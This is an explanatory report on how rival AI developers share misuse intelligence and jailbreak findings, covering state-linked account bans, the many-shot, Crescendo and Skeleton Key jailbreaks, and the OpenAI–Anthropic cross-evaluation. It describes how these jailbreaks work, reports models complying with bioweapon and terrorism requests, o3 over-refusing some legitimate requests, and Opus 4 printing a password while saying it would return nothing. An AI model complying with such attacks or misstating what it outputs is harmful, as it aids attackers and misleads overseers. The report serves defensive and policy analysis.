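# How rival AI developers share misuse intelligence and vulnerability findings

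## Joint investigations of state-linked users, from OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024 onward

Companies that build competing AI models sometimes tell each other about hostile users they have caught and weaknesses they have found. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft each published a post about the same five hacking groups, all of which had been using OpenAI's models. The groups worked for, or at least in line with, the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI dates the start of its public threat reporting to that day. Together, the posts show in outline how Microsoft's knowledge of the attackers led OpenAI to ban them.

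### From attack servers to ChatGPT accounts

Microsoft's contribution came first. The company sells the operating systems, email and cloud services that state hackers attack, and its threat intelligence team tracks those hackers. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the team was then tracking more than 300 threat actors (people or groups who misuse or attack systems), including 160 state groups. Such groups leave traces, including online identities and the servers and addresses they use to send phishing mail or control infected machines. Microsoft's analysts and software correlate these traces, so they can link a new server to a group they have followed for years.

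Microsoft's team collected activity from infrastructure that it already attributed to known groups and gave the data to OpenAI, which searched its own platform for the same people. OpenAI could see what the account owners asked its models for and what the models replied.

Neither company explained which traces in Microsoft's data matched which records in OpenAI's. A later case shows how a single shared email address can connect an anonymous customer to a known group. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hackers whom two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had written about. At least one account holder had signed up with an email address that, according to public reports, had also been used to send phishing messages.

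OpenAI then terminated the accounts it had identified, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). For most of the groups, Microsoft used the broader phrase "all accounts and assets," which presumably includes accounts on its own services.

Data may well have flowed from OpenAI to Microsoft too. Microsoft's post gives more detail than OpenAI's on what the hackers typed. It names a software flaw that the North Koreans asked about and describes a phishing email that the Iranians wanted written. It also says that Microsoft observed one of the Chinese groups asking for code with apparent malicious intent, and that the model declined. The posts do not make clear whether OpenAI gave Microsoft a view of the conversations or Microsoft saw some of them on its own cloud, where it resells OpenAI's models.

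### What the five groups wanted

OpenAI adopted Microsoft's names for hacking groups, which are based on weather. The second word of each name indicates the country: Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea, and Blizzard for Russia.

Charcoal Typhoon attacks governments, universities, telecoms networks and oil and gas companies, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. Its members used the models to research companies and security tools, to debug code and write scripts, and to produce text that was probably meant for phishing. Microsoft added that they had asked about advanced commands an intruder needs once inside a network. The other Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, has a long record of attacking US defense contractors. It used the model more like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people and regional rivals, and having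 technical papers translated. It also looked into common ways of hiding a running process.

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, wanted help with app and web code and with malware that evades detection. It also tried to generate phishing emails, including one posing as an international development agency and another meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, impersonates universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to reply with their opinions. It used the models to support this work by listing think tanks and defense specialists, drafting approach emails, and helping with basic scripting. It also asked about published flaws such as "Follina", a vulnerability in a Microsoft support tool.

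The Russian group Forest Blizzard belongs to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. It asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and requested help with simple scripts. Microsoft thought the satellite questions might relate to the war in Ukraine, while OpenAI called them open-source research.

Hardly any of these requests would have stood out in a log. Thousands of honest customers ask for translations, working scripts or the names of think tanks, and OpenAI has since begun calling such requests the "gray zone". These ones were suspicious because of who sent them, and that information came from outside OpenAI. Sharing intelligence is useful in practice because a developer that judges its users only by their prompts will miss a competent spy, who doesn't need to ask for anything a model would refuse.

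### "Limited, incremental"

OpenAI concluded that its models gave these groups only "limited, incremental" help. It relied partly on earlier tests by outside security experts, who found that GPT-4, its best model at the time, let attackers do little that they could not already do with public tools. Microsoft also said it had seen no especially novel techniques and no significant attacks using the models it monitored. Amit Yoran, head of the security firm Tenable, was unsurprised that "bad actors" used such models and thought the matter had been settled when "Pandora's Box was opened", as Bajak reported in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (2024).

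That judgment was about GPT-4 in early 2024, and it held up for a while. In October 2025, after disrupting more than 40 networks, OpenAI still found no new tactics or novel offensive capability in its hacking cases.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, whereas the hackers of 2024 had only asked questions. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite and rebuild it until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly Ukrainian and European, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A Chinese-speaking group ran a research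 program that found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment within a month.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what the average hostile user gets out of a model. The company also notes that none of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. But one person could now run a campaign that used to take a team. "Incremental" no longer describes that change, and the models involved were not Anthropic's strongest. The company found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models.

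### What the two posts left out

The February 2024 posts gave the groups' names and countries, the names other security firms use for them, and the kinds of help they had sought. Microsoft added an appendix of nine categories of AI-assisted technique, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", which it wanted added to the catalogs of attack methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. OpenAI later sorted its 2025 hacking cases under several of these categories and added similar ones.

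Neither post included the number of accounts, any prompts, an explanation of how the detection worked, or any indicators (technical traces, such as addresses or file signatures, that others can search for in their own records). The companies also did not disclose how long the accounts had been open or whether anyone had warned the people on the phishing lists.

Some of this reticence is understandable, since describing a detection method helps people evade it. But an engineer at another AI company who read both posts would have learned that Emerald Sleet used chatbots, without learning what to look for in the company's own logs. The disclosure worked as a public warning but gave rivals almost no usable intelligence, unless they received more in private, which neither company claimed for these five groups.

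### Microsoft's promise to notify other providers

Microsoft did make a general commitment to warn other providers privately. The same post sets out four principles for dealing with the state hackers, covert influence groups and criminal syndicates that Microsoft tracks. The company will act against them on its own services, regularly exchange information with others, and tell the public what it has done "as appropriate". If it detects a threat actor using another provider's AI, it will also "promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data", so that the provider can check the finding and act under its own policies.

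This commitment is substantial because Microsoft can see attackers' machines, and so will sometimes learn that a group is using Claude or Gemini before Anthropic or Google does. As worded, it also leaves any decision about bans to the recipient, who gets evidence to verify.

The wording of Microsoft's promise also limits it. Microsoft decides what data is relevant, how soon is prompt, and which groups count as threat actors. It did not promise to publish a record of its notices, so outsiders can't tell how many it has sent. The promise covers only people, so the four principles would not oblige Microsoft's staff to disclose a way of prompting a rival's model past its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it regularly exchanges information about state-affiliated actors with industry partners, and attributed this to an earlier voluntary commitment, but it took on no specific duty to notify.

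Microsoft's business ties to OpenAI are another reason not to read the February disclosure as cooperation between rivals. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, so hackers' misuse of those models was a problem for Microsoft too. ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI* calls OpenAI Microsoft's "commercial partner", and Microsoft wrote of protecting "mutual customers".

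In July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' access keys for OpenAI models to produce illicit content. Its complaint, described in ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, accuses ten foreign defendants of stealing the keys and using them to run a hacking service. Microsoft's investigators found that the thieves had scraped the keys from public websites. The lawsuit also serves as a disclosure that is slower than a private notice but available to everyone, including rival developers.

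The 2024 case shows that joint investigation works between two companies that have a shared interest and a contract, and whose lawyers had presumably already met. The evidence on whether it works between companies competing for the same customers comes from later reports.

### Tips between competitors

OpenAI published its second set of cases three months later. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five propaganda campaigns: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one run by a commercial firm in Israel. OpenAI wrote that it had passed "detailed threat indicators" to industry peers, which it did not name. For influence campaigns, the obvious peers are the social networks where the material ends up, and much of the exchange on record since then has been between AI companies and platforms. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said that it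 and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, had given each other information on scam centers that led to further investigation and bans.

Platforms also pass leads to developers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a lead from Meta prompted the investigation of an account, probably Russian, used to write articles on African politics. Many of the articles appeared in African newspapers under the name of a Norwegian-trained scholar who seems not to exist. Meta removed the Facebook pages and OpenAI banned the account. Meta competes with OpenAI in developing AI models, but it contributed its knowledge of Facebook to this case.

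The clearest public example of a tip between two developers that are purely competitors is a small case from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after being removed. Anthropic then looked for similar behavior among its own customers and found an account generating political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them read like spontaneous opinion. The posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and predicted the collapse of the opposition before the 2027 election. The same person used the same method for retail brands. Anthropic removed the account and the organization behind it, and built a detector for the pattern.

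OpenAI's tip about a ChatGPT user allowed Anthropic to run a search of Claude accounts that neither company could have done by itself. But Anthropic put the campaign in the lowest of six classes on the Breakout Scale, a common measure of how far propaganda spreads, because it reached nobody beyond its own circle of fake accounts and local influencers. It was also the only one of the nine influence campaigns in Anthropic's report that began with a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations, and the other began with a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian operations abroad.

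AI developers sometimes recognize a shared threat by reading each other's published reports. In 2024 OpenAI shut down an influence network that it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic exposed a campaign on Claude, and when OpenAI's investigators read about it they recognized the same actor. OpenAI thanked its "peers" for the detail that had made the connection possible. The case is usually described as a success for openness, and in a way it is, but the link became known only after Anthropic had found the campaign, banned it and written it up. If Anthropic had received OpenAI's data on A2Z in a searchable form in 2024, it might have caught the actor earlier. However, OpenAI did not disclose what it had passed on, and the operators may have changed every trace in between.

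Microsoft and Anthropic have also investigated a common target. In July 2026 Microsoft published research on hackers who took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Two months later Anthropic reported that the Russian group with the self-repairing malware had used that method, and cited Microsoft's work. Microsoft had studied the theft and the malware, and Anthropic had the accounts the group used to build its tools. The case resembles the one from February 2024, except that the exchange that outsiders can see took place through published reports. Some reports reach competitors before the public through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety non-profit.

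### Who receives the data

All these reports mention sharing, but most are vague about it. The table shows what the main ones disclose about where the underlying data went.

| Report | AI companies and platforms | Governments | Victims | The public | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 | Microsoft gave OpenAI traces of known attackers | No mention | No mention | Group names, countries, kinds of use, nine technique categories | Number of accounts, indicators, prompts, detection method |
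| OpenAI, May 2024 | Unnamed peers received indicators | Cooperation in general terms | No mention | Five campaigns, their targets and platforms, two web domains | Which peers received what |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Unnamed partners received indicators from the hacking cases; Meta and OpenAI exchanged scam data | No specific handover | No mention | Long case descriptions, sample posts | Most indicators, exact account numbers |
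| OpenAI, February 2026 | Meta supplied a lead | A general promise to work with authorities on scams | No mention | Long case descriptions, some of the operators' own words | The content of Meta's lead |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Industry and research partners, social platforms | Authorities, "where appropriate" | Companies that one extortion gang had robbed | Case descriptions with server addresses, domains and account names | Overall scale, partners' names, the content of OpenAI's tip |

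The last column has shrunk over time, mainly because of Anthropic. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Alexander Martin (2026) of the security news site The Record credits the company with publishing indicators that security teams can use, "unlike similar reporting" from OpenAI. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which names some domains in its reports and describes sending indicators to partners privately. But a start-up with a capable model and no ties to OpenAI gets none of those private indicators, whereas anyone can search for the addresses Anthropic publishes. Anthropic does not always print everything either. For a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, it printed a sample of the sites and made the full list available separately.

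Martin also complained that the report gave no figures for the total amount of misuse. Anthropic has come closer to a total in a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This is more than anyone published in 2024, but it covers only one company, one type of misuse, and the accounts that the company caught.

Governments seem to be getting more information. OpenAI told the relevant authorities about both the Russian and the Iranian campaign in its October 2026 report, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It is not publicly known whether another AI company received the same information. OpenAI placed the Russian operation, in Latin America, in the scale's fifth category, the highest it had recorded. The operation ran a sham research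 center, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's local employees apparently did their research in good faith, not knowing whom they worked for.

All of this rests on the companies' word and on what they choose to publish, which is awkward when a company has a stake in the subject. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, that spread the claim that AI data centers raise household electricity bills. OpenAI acknowledged that the underlying debate is legitimate. As a very large buyer of electricity, OpenAI is also a party to that debate, and outsiders cannot check the attribution from the published material alone.

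David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat disruption team and now works on adversarial security at Google, raised a different worry. He expected headlines about Claude doing harm to omit that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. In a post that Martin quotes, he wrote that unless somebody rewards companies for such reports or requires them, "they'll stop". Companies do have a reason to stop, because a developer that looks hard and publishes will appear to have more criminals among its customers than one that never looks.

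### Users whom no ban can reach

By 2026 the reports often described people who used several models at once. The writer of the articles on Africa asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and had it alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. A fake-news producer in Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, used Claude to generate 1,500 image prompts. Claude does not make images, so another company's model was probably producing the pictures. OpenAI found Russian propagandists writing prompts for a video generator that OpenAI could not identify. In such cases, the obvious company to tip off is the one that runs the other model, if investigators can work out which one it is.

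Sometimes there is no provider to notify. OpenAI banned a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report that clearly described the same campaign, already under way. According to other reports from this user, the police teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, Microsoft's promise to notify the other provider would not help, because no provider can monitor or cut off the use of a model running on a police server.

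When attackers use stolen access keys, account-based indicators lead to the victim. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties for a month using only other people's keys, mixing the traffic with that of the rightful owners. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's testing system into giving up its keys for several AI providers, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. To help a competitor, a warning about such cases would have to describe behavior, such as the order in which the intruder works or the tools they build. Behavior is harder to list than an address, but a description of it stays useful for longer. The Russian spies' agents could rebuild a piece of malware as soon as a scanner caught it, and the old file signature would then match nothing, however widely Anthropic had shared it.

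## Warning rivals about a weakness before publishing it

Anyone who learns of a weakness in a model can exploit it, whereas an indicator concerns one threat actor. Several companies' models often share the same weakness. Companies have most visibly warned each other about jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests). In 2024 Anthropic and Microsoft each warned competitors about jailbreaks before publishing them.

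### From discovery to publication

The procedure comes from coordinated disclosure, the security practice of reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. A research team finds a jailbreak, usually in its own company's model. It tries the same attack on other companies' models, using the API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) as any paying customer can. If the attack works there too, the team tells those companies, which check the finding and adjust their defenses. The team publishes after an interval.

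A flaw in ordinary software is usually confined to one product and can be safely published once the maker releases a patch. But a jailbreak exploits general patterns of behavior that the model learned in training. Developers can make it harder to use, but they seldom know that they have fixed it, so there is no clear point at which publishing becomes safe.

A company that warns its rivals earns goodwill and some claim to a warning in return. But it also gives them its research and admits that its own model has the flaw. It loses control over who knows about the attack, since one careless recipient can leak it. The recipient gets a tested attack and a head start on everyone who will read the paper, but it can no longer say it didn't know about the flaw. If the attack still works on the day of publication, customers may find out that the recipient had been warned.

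### Anthropic's notice of April 2024

The best-known notice concerned a weakness that came with longer context windows. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2 April 2024) reported that a long enough prompt of a certain kind could override a model's safety training. The technical paper behind the post, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), reported success against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a small model from the French company Mistral. A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and a public set of test questions, and the attack beat every other jailbreak in that benchmark.

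Anthropic wrote that it had briefed other AI developers in advance and had confidentially given the details to many researchers at universities and competing companies, but it named none of them. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral are likely candidates, since the attack had worked on their models. Google is another, because it had recently lengthened its context windows. However, the researchers could not include Google's models in their main comparison between companies, because Google's interface did not supply the probability data they needed. Any warning to Google may therefore have been based on inference rather than test results. Some academics already knew about the attack because they had worked on the paper, whose contributors include people from Toronto, Stanford and Harvard.

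Nobody has disclosed how long the recipients had before 2 April, or whether any of them changed a model as a result. It is also unclear whether they received Anthropic's defenses along with the attack. The defenses would have been more valuable, because the obvious ones had failed.

The mathematics explains the failure. Anil and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with its length along a power law, the same kind of curve that describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt. If *n* is the length of the attack, the model's resistance (the average negative logarithm of the probability that it gives the harmful answer) follows

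resistance = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*.

*C* sets how well the model withstands a short attack, and *α* sets how fast that resistance falls as the attack gets longer. *K* is the resistance that remains however long the attack is. A lasting defense would bring *α* close to zero or raise *K*.

The researchers tried ordinary safety training, and then training on examples of the attack itself. Both raised *C* but left *α* and *K* roughly unchanged, so the attack still worked with a longer prompt. That might be enough protection for a model with a strict limit on input length, but context windows were growing, and the paper also showed that combining the attack with other jailbreaks lowers *C* again. Cutting the maximum input length would have stopped the attack, but customers wanted long inputs.

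Anthropic had more success with changing the prompt before the model sees it. With no defense, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding sample refusals to the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while adding a plain warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. The 2% figure is for one category of request and one attack length, though the researchers saw a similar trend with shorter attacks. They had not yet measured how much the warnings would reduce the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and Anthropic did not say which defenses it had put on Claude. Still, adding warnings requires no retraining, so any rival that knew of the method could have tried it the same day.

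### Microsoft's notices about Crescendo and Skeleton Key

Although its February 2024 promise to notify other providers did not extend to jailbreaks, Microsoft sent them notices about two that year.

The first, Crescendo, leads a model toward a forbidden answer over several turns, usually fewer than ten. Microsoft wrote that it "quickly shared" its technical findings with other AI vendors so they could check whether the attack affected them and take whatever action they thought appropriate. It added that the vendors it had contacted knew of the potential impact and were focused on protecting their platforms, but this statement did not commit them to any specific action.

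Microsoft's post on the Crescendo attack described a defense as well as the threat. Each message in the attack looks harmless, so filters that check messages one at a time miss it. Microsoft found that running its existing detectors, unchanged, over the whole conversation made the attack much less effective, and any company with a filter could do the same.

The second notice is better documented. In April and May 2024 Microsoft tested a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key on seven models from six developers: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral's Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Cohere's Command R Plus. All seven complied with requests about subjects such as explosives, bioweapons and self-harm, adding only a short warning. GPT-4 resisted unless the attacker could edit the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions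 to the model. Most consumer products do not let users edit it.

Microsoft told the affected vendors before it published. Outsiders can infer which vendors it told because it had listed the models, but they cannot do the same from Anthropic's notice. The lead time is again unknown. Microsoft had already mentioned the attack, under the name Master Key, in a talk at its own Build conference, and it did not say whether the vendors knew by then.

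Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could also protect rivals' models itself, because it sells access to them on its Azure cloud and can put its own filter in front of them there. It set its Prompt Shields filter to detect Skeleton Key, which gave Azure customers who used those models some protection whether or not the developers had acted. People who used the same models elsewhere depended on the developers for protection.

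### Previews through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic and Microsoft apparently arranged these notices themselves. The Frontier Model Forum described a more organized channel in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which introduced the standing agreement of March 2025. Before that agreement, the Forum had "explored preliminary briefings" of lessons from its members' publications. It gave two examples, Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and wrote that it had helped notify researchers at the other member firms.

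At least some of the OpenAI reports described earlier therefore reached competitors through an intermediary, presumably before publication. The Forum did not identify the jailbreaks, and the many-shot attack may or may not be among them. It is also not known how far ahead the briefings came, or whether they contained anything the published versions left out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a law paper that argues for more such cooperation, says there are very few public details about how the Forum's members share information.

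With an intermediary, a researcher doesn't need to know whom to call at five other companies, and lawyers can settle the terms once instead of for every finding. The drawback is that only members receive the findings. In November 2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Cohere, whose models had failed Microsoft's test, would have received nothing through this channel.

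### When rivals test each other

In all these cases a company found a weakness through its own research and then checked whether others had it too. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more directly, each running its internal safety tests on the other's released models. Both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories. According to Felstead, the attraction of joint testing is that it avoids blind spots unique to individual labs.

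OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. Both companies tested through the API, and each relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models, such as filters, because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore show how the models behave with less protection than a real attacker would have faced.

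Most of the exercise concerned the models' own conduct, such as deception, flattery or sabotage, but Anthropic's half also produced a striking result on misuse. An automated investigator ran 50 audits of each model, each lasting about 100 turns, according to the online summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. o3, the most resistant model, was also sometimes too cautious. It refused requests it should have met in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

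OpenAI's half focused more on jailbreaks. It put 60 forbidden questions to each model, each in about 20 disguised versions, and scored the models on the most harmful tenth of attempts. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the failures by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from their automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as compliance. They also found a real weakness in the Claude models, which complied most often when a harmful request was framed as a question about history, a trick that o3 resisted better. In a separate test of whether models would guard a secret, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on the easier version. But in one of the other attempts, Opus 4 correctly identified the request as a trick in its reasoning, then printed the password in its answer while explaining why it would return nothing.

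Both companies warned, with some reason, against using the results to rank their models. OpenAI had developed its attacks against its own models, and Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the transcripts. Anthropic's text format may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic stressed that many of the routes to misuse it had studied might not work in practice.

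OpenAI did not say when or in what form the results were exchanged, but its report responds to Anthropic's findings on misuse, flattery and deception, so it had them before publication. The tests ran in June and July, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, three weeks before the public read about the older models' willingness to help with bioweapons. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was substantially better at resisting misuse, and credited a new training method in part. It did not claim that Anthropic's findings had led to the improvement, and described the findings as broadly in line with work already under way. The timing helped OpenAI as advance notice would have, but customers who stayed on the older models benefited less.

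The two companies came close to repeating the exercise in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

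Giving rivals access only to released models would have kept the main shortcoming of the 2025 exercise. Attackers can already use a weakness that a rival finds after release, whereas finding it before release would give the developer time to fix it with nobody exposed. But a company has obvious reasons not to let a competitor examine its next product, and the promise about data suggests that each side also worried about what the other might do with a large store of its outputs.

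The agreement never took effect. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that it fell through after reaching the contracts stage, and blamed a "structural trap" that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That claim is too strong, because the same two companies had completed a voluntary exercise the year before. Putting the arrangement into a binding contract may have made it harder to agree on. The companies continued to cooperate, and in mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

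### Whether to publish a flaw that nobody can fully fix

Before Anthropic published the many-shot attack, it had told rivals about it and had partial defenses of its own. It could have left the attack unpublished. Publishing gave the method to everyone, including people who would use it, and the company's experiments had just shown that training would not remove the flaw.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted outside researchers to help find a fix. It had already told many people about the attack in confidence, and hoped to encourage a culture of sharing such discoveries openly. It thought the attack was simple enough that others would probably discover it soon, if they had not already. It also believed that models at the time could not yet cause catastrophic harm, so it was better to work on the problem early.

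The likelihood of rediscovery is the most persuasive of these reasons. Other researchers had already published short versions of the attack, and everyone in the field knew that context windows were growing. Secrecy would have delayed rediscovery by perhaps a few months. The same reasoning would not justify publishing a jailbreak that took a specialist team a year to find.

Having already shared a weakness privately is a weaker reason to publish it, but it matters in practice. A company that tells many people at universities and rival firms cannot count on the weakness staying secret. Telling more people makes the warning more useful but harder to keep private.

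It is hard to judge whether publication produced better defenses. In 2025, OpenAI found that heavy many-shot attacks were "largely neutralized" on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both companies had relaxed some external filters, so the improvement probably came at least partly from training, which had not worked in 2024. That is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report how long its attacks were, and longer attacks had previously overcome a trained model's resistance. Anthropic might also have made the same progress without publishing.

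The last of Anthropic's reasons is weaker now than it was in 2024. Anil and colleagues judged that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently outweigh" the risk that attackers will adopt them, noting that few organizations yet relied on models in defense, healthcare or public infrastructure. They expected that to change quickly. A jailbreak for a model that can carry out much of an intrusion, as in Anthropic's 2026 cases, gives an attacker far more than one did in 2024, so the risk might now outweigh the benefits.

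Another argument for silence applies specifically to flaws without a full fix. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a flaw is published after it is patched, so only those who don't install the patch remain exposed. If defenders can only make an attack harder, the public description remains useful to attackers after the defenders' head start has run out. The 2024 results added to this concern because larger Claude 2.0 models tended to succumb to shorter attacks than smaller ones. Llama 2 and the small Mistral model are also downloadable, so warning their makers could not protect copies already on other people's computers.

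But a rule of waiting for a fix would mean never publishing these flaws, which would leave many people who could act on them uninformed. Microsoft advised customers who build products on other companies' models to filter inputs and outputs and to add Skeleton Key to their own tests. They could not have done so if the finding had stayed among vendors. Developers left out of the private disclosure would have had no warning, and no outsider could have checked whether the recipients had acted. A flaw that may be permanent also affects whether a model should be used in a hospital or a power grid at all. Anil and colleagues suggested that if nobody could fully prevent the attack, their findings might push governments to ask more of AI developers.

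A compromise is to disclose the flaw, the models it affects and any defense that works, but withhold the working prompts. OpenAI's 2025 report partly followed this approach. It named the styles of attack that still worked on Claude, but illustrated several of them with fairly mild examples, such as a restaurant hiding unsanitary conditions from an inspector. The largest group of prompts it printed got an AI math tutor to give away the answers. Microsoft did nearly the opposite with the Skeleton Key attack, adding it to PyRIT, its free testing tool. This makes it easier for defenders to check their own systems, but also for anyone else to use the attack.

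How well the compromise works depends on how much a bare description reveals. It would have achieved little for the many-shot attack, because anyone who understood a one-sentence description could reproduce the attack. For a jailbreak that needs careful construction, withholding the details while warning every developer whose model is vulnerable would give them useful time to respond, and the benefits of publishing the full method would have to be large to justify losing that time. But the warning has to reach all of those developers, and a preview limited to the Forum's members would have missed two of the six companies whose models were vulnerable to Skeleton Key.

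## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum could arrange previews for its members only when somebody had a paper or report ready to publish. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced a more permanent arrangement, in which all six members had signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum called the agreement the first of its kind.

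### From mandate to contract

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders asked it to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and others. For about a year before the announcement, the Forum worked with its members' technical experts and lawyers to define what the companies could share and to arrange legal protections. These had to cover each company's intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

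The companies take part voluntarily, exchange material in confidence and, for now, share it only with other members. The material must concern serious risks to national security or public safety. The Forum's main examples are advanced hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that all six members were party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". The phrase suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership.

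To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks these models pose, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must promise to help fund the Forum for at least three years. The companies outside the Forum include Mistral, Cohere, the developer of Grok, and every Chinese developer.

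### What members may send

The agreement covers three categories of information, and the Forum has kept their definitions almost unchanged since 2025.

*Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses or exploitable flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from), and other attempts to get past safeguards. Microsoft's Skeleton Key would qualify as a vulnerability under this definition.

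The agreement defines *threats* as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models", such as potential threat actors, attack vectors (the routes by which attackers get in) and cyber-threat indicators. Read literally, the definition covers people who attack a model, such as a gang that steals access keys. It fits less well people who use a model to attack someone else, such as the North Korean hackers who had ChatGPT accounts and sent ordinary requests for lists of think tanks. The Forum seems to apply the category more loosely than its wording. Meserole described the channel to Congress as covering "threat intelligence" in general, and members have used it against companies that copy their models' outputs in bulk.

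*Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum mentions help with developing CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act on its own. Companies are probably most hesitant to share information in this category. Sharing a jailbreak reveals a flaw that rivals' models may well have too, whereas sharing a new capability reveals how far a company's research has got, perhaps before the product is on sale. But these early warnings could also be the most valuable. If one company's model can give expert help with a pathogen, other companies' next models may be able to do so too, and a warning would give those companies time to prepare safeguards.

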